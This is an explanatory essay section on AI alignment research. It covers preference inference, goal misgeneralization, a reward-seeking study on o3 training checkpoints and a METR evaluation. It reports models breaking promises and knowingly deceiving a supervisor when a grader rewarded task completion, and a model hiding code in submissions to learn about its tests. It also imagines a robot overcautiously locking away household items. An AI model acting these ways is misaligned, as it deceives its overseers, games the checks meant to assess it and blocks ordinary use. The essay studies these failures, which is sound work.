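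A robot can also learn what people want by watching them, but it has to consider which concepts they are using. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can only reach the bakery by walking through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realize she can do this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

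Methods for inferring what people want usually make that assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's preferences, $R$, together with her picture of how the world works, $W$, from her path:

$$P(R, W \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, W)\cdot P(R, W)$$

Alice is just as likely to take this route if she loves the bakery but doesn't know about the shortcut as if she knows about it and prefers the restaurant. To tell which is true, the observer needs to see her on other routes, including one where she can reach the bakery without a shortcut.

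The researchers tried both methods on simple mazes with shortcuts that some walkers overlooked. In the hardest case, a walker who missed the shortcuts reached her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The usual method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the easier ones right. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint method's (0.97) than with the usual method's (0.76), but these correlations are based on only four cases.

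The experiment shows that ignoring a person's concepts can lead a program to the wrong conclusion about her values. It is weaker evidence that people consider others' concepts without prompting, because the instructions explained that walkers might not notice the shortcuts. The researchers also specified in advance which feature a walker might miss. A robot in a real kitchen might have to decide, without such help, whether a parent who walked past a tin lid wanted it there or had not seen it.

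### Right rewards and wrong goals

Early experiments on goals used simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was here, since the agent got points only for the coin.

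In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Children with a shape bias would presumably have chosen the line. Neither choice is right or wrong, because the training didn't specify whether the goal was a colour or a shape.

Some agents kept pursuing a tool after it had stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn points, with too few keys to open every chest. When keys were plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on short games in which monsters were almost always present. The agent collected shields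 for protection and kept favouring them after the monsters were gone.

More varied training helped in both sets of experiments. The coin agent did much better when 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place, and Shah and colleagues' agent stopped hoarding shields when it trained on longer games. By analogy, adding a few tin lids to the robot's training examples might make a large difference. But somebody would have to think to include them, along with other objects such as broken glass and upturned drawing pins.

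These games are good evidence that a learner can adopt an unintended goal when its training fits both that goal and the intended one. They don't show that the learner had the right concept and pursued something else, since an agent that runs past a coin may never have learned to treat coins as a kind of thing. A language example from Shah and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They gave Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten example conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher sometimes replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, and its instructions called for an answer once all the values were known, but it had apparently learned from the examples to ask at least one question first. Today's models would be very unlikely to make this mistake, but it shows that examples can outweigh an instruction.

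Training can also change a model's behaviour more widely than its developers intended. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how extra training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave on many others. These models extend a narrow lesson too far, unlike the coin agent, which learned too little about what the coin was for.

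### When a grader rewards something else

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can understand what people want and do something else. The paper studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model returned 4 after a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

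This behaviour is hard to measure because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader usually act alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs, by training them on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature $f$ while the developer prefers its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies produce the feature:

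$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the developer. The gap is zero if a model ignores both, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows the developer. Giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might generalize them to everyone else.

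The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
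| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, it recalled that the company's leadership wanted honesty, described its own plan as deception and went ahead. This shows a model that has the concept of honesty, applies it correctly to its own situation and acts against it.

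On questions of programming style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient. The method also mostly worked on models whose loyalties the researchers had chosen themselves.

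These results come from unreleased versions of one model, in which researchers had planted beliefs. They don't show how often a released model prioritizes its grader, and they don't involve household objects. But they show that knowing what people want doesn't determine what a model will do. If a robot was rewarded in training for clearing away only knives and scissors, teaching it more about tin lids might not make it clear those away too.

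### When possible uses crowd out intended ones

A model could also be too good at seeing what can be done with objects. A drinking glass or a plate can break into sharp pieces, and a ruler can cut soft food. A robot that reasoned this way about everything in the house might lock up the crockery, the picture frames and the stationery. It might also put the knives in the toy chest because the chest is empty, the right size and has a lid. The robot's judgments about affordances would be correct, but it would be ignoring what the things are for and what the family wants to keep doing with them.

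People have some protection against this, because from about the age of six they think of an artifact as having a purpose its maker gave it. The same habit slowed the seven-year-olds who failed to see a full box as a step. Functional fixedness makes puzzles harder, but in a shared home it may also keep people from using one another's belongings in unwelcome ways. Training models to find unusual uses for objects could weaken a similar restraint in them, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

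Whether an unusual solution is welcome depends on the setting. Rane and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with a move that he said no human would have made. A self-driving car that surprised other drivers in the same way would be dangerous. In Go, a program can safely try any move the rules allow. A family's instructions leave most of what it wants unsaid, so an action they don't forbid may still be unwelcome.

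There is already some evidence of this problem in software. Højmark and colleagues recount that when METR, an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. Submissions are meant for showing one's work, but they also make it possible to run code where the tests are, and the model used them that way although nobody had intended it. The idea that it would treat a toy chest the same way is conjecture, since it may have learned this particular trick from being rewarded for passing tests.

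Most affordance tests would miss such mistakes because they measure only whether a use would work. A better test would include objects that would work but that their owner would not want used, such as a wedding photograph for propping open a door. A model would pass only if it recognized that the photograph would work and still chose something else.
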